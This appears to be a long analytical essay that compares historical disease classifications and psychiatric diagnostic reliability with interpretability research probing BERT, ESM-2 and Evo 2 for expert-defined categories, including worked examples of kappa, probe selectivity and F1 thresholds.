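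Few of his successors accepted this. René Laennec, who invented the stethoscope, soon gave pleurisy a sign of its own, a bleating sound in the chest that he attributed to fluid, but within a generation physicians in Paris had again weakened the link between sign and disease. Doctors still diagnose pleurisy and still suspect it when breathing causes sharp pain. But the word now means inflammation of a membrane, which can result from a viral infection, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or an autoimmune disease, so a doctor who diagnoses pleurisy has to look for the cause as well.

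### Dropsy and Bright's disease

Dropsy was swelling caused by a build-up of fluid. From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, physicians regarded it as a disease in its own right, as Pal and Kaskel (2016) recount in *History of Nephrotic Syndrome and Evolution of its Treatment*. By the 1820s, physicians knew that diseases of the heart, liver and lungs could cause it. Richard Bright, a physician at Guy's Hospital in London, identified kidney disease as another cause.

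Bright tested urine by holding a spoonful over a candle. If it turned cloudy or curdled, it contained albumen, a protein. *Richard Bright (1789–1858)* says he supported his case with 23 patients observed between 1825 and 1827. *Book Reviews*, an anonymous notice of December 1827, quotes his main finding. He had found obvious kidney damage whenever he examined the body of a patient who had had dropsy and coagulable urine. Where the dropsy came from liver disease, the urine generally did not coagulate and the kidneys were healthy.

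These findings split dropsy using evidence that had played no part in defining it. Bright also made at least one prediction that could have proved wrong. *Dr. Bright's Reports of Medical Cases in Guy's Hospital*, a review from January 1828, describes a bricklayer whose legs swelled after he drank cold beer and lay on damp grass. Before the man died, Bright recorded what he expected the kidneys to look like, and the dissection confirmed it. The reviewer was less sure than Bright that the kidneys had caused the swelling. In another patient, a sailor, one lung was also badly diseased, and the reviewer suspected that this damage was much older than Bright believed.

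Pathologists soon began to divide the new category, Bright's disease, as well. Bright had described three kinds of damaged kidney and said that he was "by no means confident" that they were separate diseases. Later pathologists counted five, six or eight. In 1856, Flint complained in *The Abnormal Conditions of the Kidneys in Bright's Disease* that it was hard to say what the disease was. Albumen and swelling sometimes occurred without visible damage to the kidneys, and damage occurred without either. Some of the eight forms also looked like stages of a single process, so the number depended partly on whether a pathologist counted appearances or diseases.

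The differences mattered to patients. In *The Clinical Diagnosis of Bright's Disease* (1883), Purdy called the single name "unscientific and inappropriate". He described doctors who found albumen, diagnosed Bright's disease and told the patient the case was hopeless. Many of these patients had an inflammation of the kidney's small tubes that often responded to treatment. Another form, in which the kidney slowly scarred and shrank, was common among people who had gout or worked with lead.

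Pathologists needed better instruments to sort this out. According to Weening and Jennette's *Historical milestones in renal pathology* (2012), until the 1950s pathologists depended on autopsies, which mostly showed how a disease ended. Franz Volhard and Theodor Fahr produced a widely accepted classification in 1914 by combining microscopy with patients' symptoms. But they looked for the source of the leaking protein in the kidney's tubes, when it was in the filters that feed them. Needle biopsies later let doctors examine kidney tissue from living patients, and new staining methods revealed deposits left by the immune system. With these methods, doctors divided what had been one disease into many.

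Much of Bright's original cluster survives as nephrotic syndrome, which combines swelling, heavy loss of protein in the urine, low blood protein and high blood fats. Doctors still find this category useful, though they know it has several causes. Pal and Kaskel describe an international study that enrolled 521 children with the syndrome between 1967 and 1974 and biopsied each before steroid treatment. About 77% had a form in which the kidney looks almost normal under an ordinary microscope. Children with other lesions responded less well and less consistently to steroids. Doctors could use the syndrome to decide whom to treat, but knowing the lesion helped predict who would recover.

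### Continued fever

Early nineteenth-century physicians called a fever "continued" if it persisted for days or weeks and "intermittent" if it came and went on a regular schedule. Many patients with continued fever had a rash, a headache and a clouded mind. Physicians disagreed about whether these patients had one disease or several.

The first strong evidence for separating typhoid from typhus came from the intestines. In 1829, the Paris physician Pierre Louis reported that patients who died of what he called typhoid, meaning "like typhus", had swollen or ulcerated patches in the small intestine. William Gerhard, an American who had studied with Louis, examined the same patches during an 1836 typhus epidemic in Philadelphia and found them healthy. William Jenner then compared 66 fatal cases at the London Fever Hospital. His study, published in 1849, found the intestinal damage in patients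 with one pattern of symptoms, which included scattered rose-coloured spots, but not in patients with a darker, denser rash. Jenner also traced where patients had lived and found that people who fell ill in the same house usually had the same fever.

Sorting the patients by their rash, their intestines or the pattern of infection gave nearly the same groups, which would be a strange coincidence if there were only one disease. Bacteriologists later traced typhoid to a species of *Salmonella*, which spreads through contaminated food and water, and typhus to a different bacterium, which body lice carry. Cleaning a city's water supply can therefore control typhoid but not typhus.

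Doctors still recognized fever as a symptom, and differences in rash remained useful at the bedside. The old category also remained surprisingly useful for treatment. Nineteenth-century doctors could offer little beyond nursing for either typhus or typhoid, and chloramphenicol, an antibiotic introduced in the late 1940s, worked against both.

Some categories based on symptoms have changed much less. Nordenfelt's example is diabetes, which the ancient physician Aretaeus described as unquenchable thirst and a constant flow of urine. Researchers traced it to the pancreas around 1890 and to a shortage of insulin in 1921. Nordenfelt thinks Aretaeus and the discoverers of insulin were describing roughly the same patients, though the modern definition excludes some whom Aretaeus would have included.

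Wilson would object to much of this account, because saying that Bright's disease "was really" several diseases judges an old concept by a modern one, as though the modern one were final. He draws on Ludwik Fleck, a physician and philosopher who argued in the 1930s that the blood test for syphilis had changed what the word "syphilis" meant. The warning is fair, since today's categories will change too. But the case for splitting continued fever does not depend on the modern definitions being final. Only someone who separated the two fevers could predict what an autopsy would show and which fever the neighbours would catch.

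Modern medicine classifies only some diseases by cause. The French statistician Jacques Bertillon based his 1893 international list of causes of death mainly on the part of the body affected. He knew this was superficial, but he wanted statistics that would stay comparable while theories changed. The list's descendant, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, uses more than one principle. The tenth revision puts some infections in a chapter defined by cause and heart disease in one defined by location, and it has a separate chapter for symptoms that fit nowhere else.

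### Agreement between psychiatrists

Psychiatry kept classifying by symptoms because it seldom had other evidence. Emil Kraepelin, whose categories still shape the field, admitted in the early twentieth century that the causes of most mental disorders were unknown. As a result, he said, almost all notions of disease at the time contained the errors of a symptom-based approach.

By the 1970s, psychiatrists often gave the same patient different diagnoses. The American Psychiatric Association tried to fix this in 1980 with the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III). The manual replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria and, for most disorders, took no position on causes. A major depressive episode, for example, required low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight other symptoms, for at least two weeks.

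The usual measure of agreement between clinicians is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the fact that two people who diagnose at random will sometimes agree:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of patients on whom the clinicians agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each clinician makes the diagnosis. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that two clinicians each assess the same 100 patients for depression:

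| | B diagnoses depression | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnoses depression | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A does not | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 patients, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, both would diagnose depression in 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of patients, and neither would in 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so p_e is 0.65.

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

As with F1 scores, the result depends on how common the category is. If A had diagnosed depression in ten patients and B in nine, with two in common, they would still have agreed on 85 of the 100. But kappa would have been only about 0.13, because 83 of those 85 would be patients neither had diagnosed with depression.

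Explicit criteria made diagnoses more consistent, but agreement between clinicians remained low for some disorders. In the DSM-5 field trials, which Regier and colleagues reported in 2013, pairs of clinicians who separately interviewed the same patients reached a kappa of just 0.28 for major depressive disorder.

Kappa measures reliability, which is how consistently clinicians apply a category. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether the category picks out a real and distinct condition. Two physicians in 1770 could have pressed a thumb into patients' swollen legs and agreed on dropsy almost every time. Their kappa might have been close to 1, even though some of the patients had heart disease and others had liver or kidney disease. Low reliability limits validity, since clinicians who disagree about a patient can't all be right, but high reliability shows only that they have learned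 the same rule.

In a 1970 paper on schizophrenia, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze had already proposed testing a diagnosis's validity with five kinds of evidence: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, criteria that exclude other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their families. They applied the list to patients diagnosed with schizophrenia who were likely to recover. Follow-up and family studies suggested to them that these patients had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. Their approach resembles Jenner's because the course of an illness and its pattern in families might not have matched the symptoms.

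Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky set a stricter standard in 2003. In their view, a diagnosis defined by symptoms is valid only if a natural boundary separates it from similar conditions, so that few patients have a mixture of symptoms. Without such a boundary, it needs a more fundamental defining feature, such as the extra chromosome in Down syndrome. They thought few psychiatric diagnoses had met this standard, but many had utility, meaning they told clinicians something useful about a patient's likely future or response to treatment. Critics can reply that the boundary requirement is too strict, because high blood pressure is worth diagnosing even though it shades gradually into normal blood pressure.

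### Brain scans and circular evidence

Brain scans seem to offer psychiatry what dissection gave Morgagni and Bright, a way to link illness to physical changes in organs. Tymofiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry*, reviewed 96 studies of brain connectivity and psychiatric disorders or symptoms in young people. They write that diagnosis currently rests on symptoms and that the field urgently needs diagnosis based on the brain. But many of the studies compared groups defined by those same symptom-based diagnoses.

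Using the result to validate the diagnosis is circular, because a classifier that learns to predict DSM labels from scans is scored on its agreement with the DSM. A successful classifier has found something that accompanies the label, which might be the disorder's cause, one of its effects, or the medication that patients take. If the classifier fails, the fault may lie with the scan or with the label. In one of the reviewed studies, of 46 young people, brain activity at rest separated patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder from healthy controls with 76.1% accuracy. Nobody can tell from that figure whether the errors came from the scanner's limits or from grouping patients who never belonged in one category.

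Judging a test by how well it matches an existing diagnosis can mislead researchers. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with the same DSM diagnosis, 60 have disease A and 40 have disease B. One scan detects disease A perfectly. Another detects the effects of poor sleep, which 90 of the patients have. The first scan therefore identifies 60% of the patients with the diagnosis and the second identifies 90%, so researchers would prefer the second and might discard the first, although only the first detects a disease. Bright's candle test might also have been discarded if he had judged it by how well it identified dropsy, since it was usually negative when the swelling was due to the liver.

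Some of the reviewed studies partly avoid this circularity. One compared symptoms and diagnoses directly in 60 young people with bipolar disorder, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, anxiety or similar problems. The severity of certain symptoms was related to connections of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, but the diagnoses were not. The study was small and only replaced one reading of symptoms with another. In a second study, researchers scanned 20 adolescents with post-traumatic stress disorder before therapy and found that features of their brain networks predicted how much their symptoms would improve. They still chose participants by diagnosis, but they tested the scans against an outcome that the diagnosis did not already determine.

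### A model trained on the case notes of 1770

The same circularity can arise with a model that has never seen a diagnosis. Researchers could train a language model on thousands of case notes written around 1770, with every disease name deleted. They might then find features inside it that match hundreds of Sauvages' disease species, with high F1 scores on held-out notes, while a random baseline finds almost none.

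This would show that the species are in the data and that the model represents them. The notes would contain recurring combinations of symptoms that Sauvages did not make up. It would also suggest that physicians described patients fairly consistently, which is roughly what a high kappa shows.

A match between the model's categories and the experts' species would be almost no evidence about whether each species had its own cause. The notes would read much the same whether dropsy was one disease or four, so a match would be about equally likely either way. Hardly any of the notes would record what happened when someone heated the urine, so the model would lack the observation Bright used to separate one kind of dropsy from another, and more notes of the same kind would not supply it.

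Even the evidence that the symptoms occurred together in patients would be weaker than it looks. Physicians who had read Galen, or had learned from teachers who had, felt for a hard pulse when they suspected pleurisy and wrote it down when they believed they had found it. Sauvages compiled his species from the same tradition. If the model linked the hard pulse to pain in the side, it might have learned what physicians expected to find, and deleting the word "pleurisy" from the notes would not remove that expectation. The cluster could therefore fail even Slater's modest test for a natural kind, that some of its properties reliably indicate the others, because it might exist as a stable cluster only in what physicians wrote.

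Categories based on symptoms often helped physicians predict what would happen to a patient and decide what to do about it, as a defender of Sauvages could point out. According to one Hippocratic aphorism, for example, a pleurisy lasting more than fourteen days would lead to pus in the chest. Intermittent fever, a category defined by the timing of symptoms, was usually malaria. Peruvian bark, which contains quinine, worked against it long before anyone knew about the parasite. A model that rediscovered intermittent fever would have found a category that could save lives.

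However, the reply has to be made separately for each category. *Eighteenth-Century Nosology and Its Survivors* calls Peruvian bark the only specific remedy then known, so most of the distinctions among the 2,400 species could not have led to a treatment that worked for one species but not another. Categories also guided treatments that did no good. In the sixteenth century, physicians argued for a generation about where to bleed a patient with pleurisy, and the anatomist Andreas Vesalius proposed that it should usually be the right arm, because of a vein he had newly traced. To find out which of the model's categories were useful, the researchers would need records of who recovered, who died and what the treatments changed. They would then have to check whether Sauvages' species predicted these outcomes better than a much shorter list did.

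## Language models and the stages of grammatical analysis

In the well-known paper *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for grammar inside BERT, Google's 2018 language model. BERT learned by guessing hidden words in ordinary text, much as ESM-2 did with amino acids, and it was given no grammatical labels. A model trained on case notes from 1770 might find disease categories that the physicians who wrote the notes already believed in, but most of the people who wrote BERT's training text followed the rules of grammar without thinking about parts of speech. Expert writing is therefore a weaker explanation if BERT's categories match those of linguists.

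NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In its classical pipeline, a series of programs analyses a sentence, and each program builds on the output of the one before. For the sentence "Toronto fired the coach because she lost", the stages are roughly these:

1. Parts of speech: "fired" is a verb and "coach" is a noun.
2. Constituents: "the coach" is a phrase.
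3. Dependencies: "Toronto" is the subject of "fired".
4. Entities: "Toronto" is the name of a team here, not a city.
5. Semantic roles: Toronto did the firing, and the coach was the one it happened to.
6. Coreference: "she" is the coach.

Tenney and colleagues trained probes for these six tasks and two others concerned with meaning. They applied the probes to BERT's layers, the successive steps of its computation. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and the larger has 24. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by parsing (constituents and dependencies), entities, semantic roles and coreference. BERT seemed to have learned both the linguists' categories and the order in which engineers had arranged them.

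### Two ways to place a category in a layer

Probes can often read the same category from many layers, so it isn't obvious which layer a category belongs to. Tenney and colleagues measured this in two ways. First, they gave each probe a weighted average of all the layers and let training choose the weights, which add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

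centre of gravity = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + …

Here s₁ is the weight on layer 1, and layer 0 holds the words before BERT has combined them with their context.

For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. One could use only layer 0, the next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ₁ is the improvement in F1 from adding layer 1, then

expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + …) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

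The table gives invented results for a model with four layers.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, weight | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Parts of speech, F1 with layers up to this one | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Coreference, weight | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coreference, F1 with layers up to this one | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

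The centre of gravity is 1.7 for parts of speech and 2.6 for coreference. For the expected layer, the gains for parts of speech are 0.12, 0.03, 0.01 and 0, which gives 0.21/0.16, or about 1.3. For coreference they are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06, which gives 0.58/0.20, or 2.9. Both measures place parts of speech at an earlier layer than coreference. The measures can disagree when a late layer contains information that an earlier layer has already supplied, because the late layer gets some weight but adds no gain.

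These are averages over many sentences, and individual sentences can break the order. One of the test sentences began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layer 2 or 3, the probes had identified Toronto as what the verb acts on, but they changed its entity type from place to organisation only between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role therefore came before the entity type, which reverses the pipeline order. In a sentence about an organisation called China Today, the probes first labelled the name as a common noun and a date, then as a proper noun and an organisation in layers 3 to 5. Tenney and colleagues concluded that higher-level information can revise lower-level decisions. A strict pipeline doesn't allow this, since each program finishes before the next one starts.

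Tenney and colleagues also warned that any probe can miss a pattern that is there, and that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it.

### What else could produce the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested how closely each measure follows the pipeline across the eight tasks. The expected layer followed it very closely, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation for the centre of gravity was only 0.32, which could easily be chance with so few tasks.

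Niu and colleagues do not accept even the strong correlation as evidence of a pipeline. They argue that the tasks most concerned with meaning have no particular location in BERT. Small gains come from layers throughout the model, so averaging the layer numbers gives a figure somewhere in the middle. For example, if each of 24 layers contributed equally to a task, its expected layer would be 12.5, even though nothing special happens there. In the original results, all eight tasks had their largest gain within the first four layers, and six had it in the first. How evenly a task's gains were spread across layers also tracked the pipeline order closely, with an absolute correlation of 0.87. The results therefore fit the/claim that BERT handles meaning in more layers about as well as the claim that it handles meaning in later ones.

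Even allowing for this objection, performance on some tasks keeps improving with later layers, while on others it stops improving after the first few. The tasks differ in the direction Tenney and colleagues reported, but this difference falls well short of showing that the model analyzes language in a series of stages.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe and ran it on ten other tasks with 20 different random starting points. Two of the tasks concerned the surface of a sentence, such as its length, and the rest concerned syntax or meaning. They compared the layer order with the pipeline order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.50 with all ten tasks but 0.13 without the two surface tasks, so there was hardly any order between syntax and meaning. The best layer also varied from sentence to sentence and between training runs. The word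 that the probe relied on stayed stable. It used the verb to detect tense and the subject noun to detect whether the subject was singular. Niu and colleagues think that BERT's activity has a linguistic basis, but that layers are a poor way to describe it.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings but offered another explanation, based on the distance between the words a probe must use. They call this distance the context length. A probe needs only a word or two to label a short name, whereas coreference may link words at opposite ends of a long sentence. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and one other task, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. A task could therefore appear to be processed in later layers because its examples have longer contexts, regardless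 of its stage in grammatical analysis.

Their clearest case compares dependencies with entities. Dependencies had the lower expected layer within every range of context lengths, but the higher one overall when the test set was made up of long dependencies and fairly short names. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In the same way, a hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because more of its cases are severe.

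Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks by freely choosing context lengths for each task, so the order doesn't depend on BERT alone. However, seven tasks can be arranged in 5,040 ways, so context length can't produce just any order, and some tasks stay ahead of others whichever lengths are chosen. Choosing lengths separately for each task also leaves more room for the order to change than using the same lengths for all of them. When the researchers gave both tasks in a pair the same mix of lengths, the gap between them shrank by as much as 86% for some pairs and grew for others, and for some the order still reversed.

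### The order in newer models

BERT is small and old by current standards, so its order might have been peculiar to its design. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. In an October 2025 version, they reported an order similar to BERT's on eight English tasks.

This makes a quirk of BERT an unlikely explanation. It is much weaker evidence against Slobodkin and colleagues' explanation, because context length depends on the test sentences, not the model. If coreference examples are longer than part-of-speech examples, they are longer for all 25 models, and that difference could produce the same order in every model. Agreement between bird classifiers had the same weakness when they had the same kind of eyes.

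Li and Subramani also studied two properties of single words in more detail, and the version they published in 2026 concentrates on these. One is inflection, such as the past tense in "walked". The other is the word's dictionary form, or lemma, which for "walked" is "walk". They tested fewer models in Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish than in English.

Linear probes identified the lemma well in early layers and then did steadily worse, with accuracy falling from about 0.9 to 0.3 in one relative of BERT. For inflection, accuracy stayed mostly between 0.9 and 1.0 from the first layer to the last, so this result doesn't show which layer, if any, computes inflection. The high accuracy on inflection in early layers is unsurprising, since the English ending "-ed" is visible in the input.

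### When the probe does the work

All these studies rely on probes, and a probe trained on labels may learn the category from them instead of detecting it in the model. Hewitt and Liang devised the standard check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task for parts of speech, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "coach" might always be a 7 and "fired" always a 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them.

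Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy. One scores 95% on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 2 points. The other scores 70% on the control task, for a selectivity of 27 points. The first could have reached 97% largely by memorising individual words, because most English words have one usual part of speech. The second has little capacity to memorise, so its accuracy depends much more on how the model represents the words.

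Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. Probes on ELMo's second layer were about as accurate for parts of speech as probes on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but they were far more selective. This suggests that they relied less on the identity of each word, and that the second layer had learned something about parts of speech that accuracy alone didn't reveal. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second but much less selective, probably because the word was easier to identify from the first layer.

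Selectivity depends on the probe as well as the model, and researchers must choose a probe before they can measure it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore proposes measuring how hard it is to extract the labels from the model's activity, as well as how accurately the trained probe predicts them.

In Li and Subramani's study, probes for inflection had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages, while probes for the lemma had almost none. Li and Subramani interpret this as evidence that the models use rules for inflection but memorise lemmas. The evidence for rules in inflection is good, since the same endings recur on thousands of words. But low selectivity for the lemma was close to inevitable, because a word nearly always determines its lemma, just as it determines its random label in a control task. Comparing the two tasks therefore can't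 distinguish rules from memorisation.

Niu and colleagues found evidence of parts of speech in BERT without using part-of-speech labels. They trained a probe to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, meaning how many levels of phrases are nested inside one another. The probe relied on prepositions mostly in low layers, around layer 3 on average, and on nouns around layer 7. Because the probe had no labels from which to learn this difference, the difference probably came from BERT. The result also counts against the pipeline, which puts nouns and prepositions in the same stage.

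### Properties that the task never needed

Even a selective probe can find a property that doesn't help the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help.

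After training, the models were probed for tense using new sentences, half in the past and half in the present, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table compares models trained on the past-tense pairs with models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The first model adds up the word vectors, and the others process the sentence in both directions.

| Model | Probe accuracy for tense, ordinary pairs | Probe accuracy for tense, past-tense pairs only |
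|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Two-way reader, average | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Two-way reader, maximum | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Two-way reader, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

Whether tense could have been useful made almost no difference. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so memorised verbs can't explain the result. The 80% accuracy was not a sign that these models judge inference by checking tense.

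Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again with hardly any difference between the two versions of the task. The high scores thus reflect the vectors' earlier training, in which tense may well have been useful. This matters for BERT because Tenney and colleagues probed it without training it further. Its original training task was to guess hidden words, and knowing the tense helps with that.

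A further experiment rules out this reply, though only for a toy problem. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, and no earlier training could have made it useful. Probes still detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models kept less of this irrelevant information, presumably because they had less capacity. So large models may be particularly likely to contain categories that they don't use. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, the type of network to which BERT and most later language models belong, but the argument does not depend on the older designs they tested.

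### Removing a property

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used in a 2021 experiment, tests more directly whether a model uses a property. To remove a property from BERT's activity, they trained a linear probe to detect the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activity to the part of BERT that predicts a word. For comparison, they separately deleted the same number of random directions.

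Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, greatly reduced BERT's accuracy. BERT had predicted about 94% of words correctly when it could see them in the input. This fell to about 62% without part-of-speech information, compared with about 90% after the random deletions. Removing information about where phrases start did not reduce BERT's accuracy, although probes could detect these starts with about 85% accuracy.

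The results for dependencies are much harder to interpret. There are dozens of dependency labels, and the procedure had to delete over 700 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activity before the probes failed. Accuracy fell to about 7%, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to about 12%. Almost any model would fail after losing that much of its activity, so the test provides little evidence about whether BERT needs dependencies in particular.

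In 2025, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer addressed this problem by comparing the original removal procedure with two more precise ones. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the average activity for each label, which is a single direction for a two-way distinction such as past and present. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from detecting the property. Both removed the target property with less damage to other information, so a drop in performance after either is applied is better evidence that the model was using that property.

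All of these methods leave some uncertainty. They remove only what a linear probe can read, and a network might use the same information in a more complicated form. They also remove whatever always accompanies the property, so if BERT relied on some other trait that nouns share, deleting the noun direction could delete that trait too.

Researchers can also change a property. Li and Subramani added a direction to a model's activity to shift a word's inflection, for instance from past to present, and checked whether a probe's reading changed. On average it changed almost completely, but in some layers of the Qwen2.5 models the effect fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a complete change, even though probes could detect inflection there as well as in any other layer. Because Li and Subramani didn't examine the words the model went on to produce, their experiment shows that researchers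 can alter the representation, but not that the model's output depends on it.

### Whether the order is a procedure

There is evidence that BERT uses parts of speech as well as representing them. It learns to represent them without labels, and its predictions worsen far more when researchers delete this information than when they delete random directions from its representations. BERT also represents phrase boundaries, but its word predictions don't seem to depend on them, at least at the point where Elazar and colleagues removed them. It is still unclear from these experiments whether BERT uses dependencies.

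The evidence for the order is weaker. Later layers tend to contribute more to tasks about meaning, but this comes partly from longer examples and partly from gains spread thinly over the whole network. Showing that BERT follows a procedure would require evidence that the later analyses depend on the earlier ones. If BERT worked out grammatical dependencies from parts of speech, deleting part-of-speech information in a low layer should ruin the dependencies in higher layers, while deleting dependency information should leave parts of speech intact. An average layer number can't show this, because two analyses running in parallel would produce the same numbers if one finished sooner.

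It is also doubtful that experts follow the pipeline. Niu and colleagues point out that the pioneers of machine translation wanted each level of analysis to pass its ambiguities on to the next, so that a program would not settle on one reading too early. The strict sequence became popular only from the late 1970s, and researchers on human language soon described it as a convenient abstraction. Some called human sentence processing "highly flexible" and "even opportunistic". The late change in the probes' predictions about Toronto may resemble how people read more closely than the classical pipeline does.

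## Protein and genome models and the biologists' databases

Protein and genome models are the strongest case of models rediscovering expert categories without labels. Evolution produced the amino acid sequences ESM-2 was trained on, and biologists had no part in it, whereas BERT learned from sentences whose writers already followed the rules of grammar.

However, biologists and ESM-2 share some evidence. Evolution keeps essential stretches of a protein nearly unchanged across species, and biologists often define domains by looking for such stretches. Simon and Zou cite research suggesting that models like ESM-2 mainly store which amino acids change together over evolution, rather than the physics of how proteins fold. A curator and a model can therefore identify the same domain from the same evolutionary evidence. The domain would still be a real pattern, but the match wouldn't show that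 ESM-2 represents the domain's function.

### Counting matches with Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou used the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. They ran 5 million protein sequences through ESM-2 and recorded its activity at each amino acid.
2. For each layer, they trained 20 sparse autoencoders with different settings.
3. They rescaled every feature so that its highest activity on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins was 1.
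4. They turned each feature into an on/off signal at five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8). For each pair of a feature and a category, they kept the threshold with the best F1 score.
5. In each layer, they kept the autoencoder whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot.
6. They counted a pair as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 both on the proteins used to find it and on the held-out proteins.

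Raising the threshold can turn a poor match into a good one. If a protein family has 100 members and a feature is active on 400 proteins, including all 100, then at a threshold of 0 its precision is 0.25 and its F1 score is 0.40. If its activation exceeds 0.8 on only 100 proteins, 90 of them in the family, a threshold of 0.8 raises the F1 score to 0.90. But ESM-2 also passes the weaker activity to its later layers, so the higher score describes only the feature's strongest activity.

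The 0.5 cutoff is also lenient. Because recall counts whole domains, a feature that is active once in every domain has perfect recall, and it then needs a precision of only about one third:

F1 = 2 × 0.34 × 1.00 / (0.34 + 1.00) ≈ 0.51

About two thirds of the positions where such a feature is active could lie outside the category it matches. The barrel proteins are a similar case. Besides f/1503, two features match TonB-dependent receptor barrels, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, but both respond to barrel-shaped proteins in general, so the Swiss-Prot label is too narrow for them. Other features are narrower than their labels. For example, Swiss-Prot marks the whole protein kinase domain, while three features are active on different parts of the kinase binding site.

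Simon and Zou's largest count, 2,548 matches in one layer, probably refers to pairs of a feature and a category, because they also report that Swiss-Prot labels match fewer than 20% of the features, or fewer than about 2,000 per layer. Much of the contrast with single neurons comes from the size of the dictionary. The best layer had 46 matches among 320 neurons (14%), compared with 2,548 among 10,240 features (25%). The rise from 15 matched categories to 143 is harder to dismiss, although a dictionary 32 times larger has more chances to cover each category.

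The best evidence in the study is still the control with shuffled weights, which produced no matches with Swiss-Prot's biological categories. Simon and Zou searched for matches the same way in both models, so neither chance nor the search itself is a good explanation for the original matches. They tried only six autoencoder settings per layer for the shuffled model, compared with 20 for the real one, but less tuning is unlikely to explain a drop from thousands of matches to none.

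### Genes and binding sites in Evo 2

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a much larger model, trained on DNA, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, by predicting each base from the ones before it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 26 of a version with 7 billion parameters. According to *Interpreting Evo 2*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the project, the team chose this layer because its features looked the most interesting on first inspection.

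In animals and plants, most genes consist of exons, which the cell keeps in the final genetic message, and introns, which it cuts out. To find features for these parts, Brixi and colleagues took 50 segments of human DNA and gave each feature a score:

score = Σ aᵢ(4mᵢ − 3)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activity at base i, and mᵢ is 1 if the base belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the total activity inside the category minus three times the activity outside it. A feature with 40 units of activity inside scores 10 if it has 10 units outside, and −20 if it has 20.

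The researchers looked through the features that scored well most often and picked one each for coding regions, introns, the start of an exon and the end of an exon. They then measured the four features on 1,000 human genes. For the exon-start feature, they counted the first 25 bases of an exon as correct. They chose that length after seeing where the feature was active, so its score on those genes is partly a result of that choice.

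The coding feature is also active on bacterial genes, which suggests that it responds to something more general than the layout of human genes. The researchers applied the four features to a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data, and the features picked out the gene's exons and introns. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the training data included the African elephant, a close relative. The researchers had also worked out the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's.

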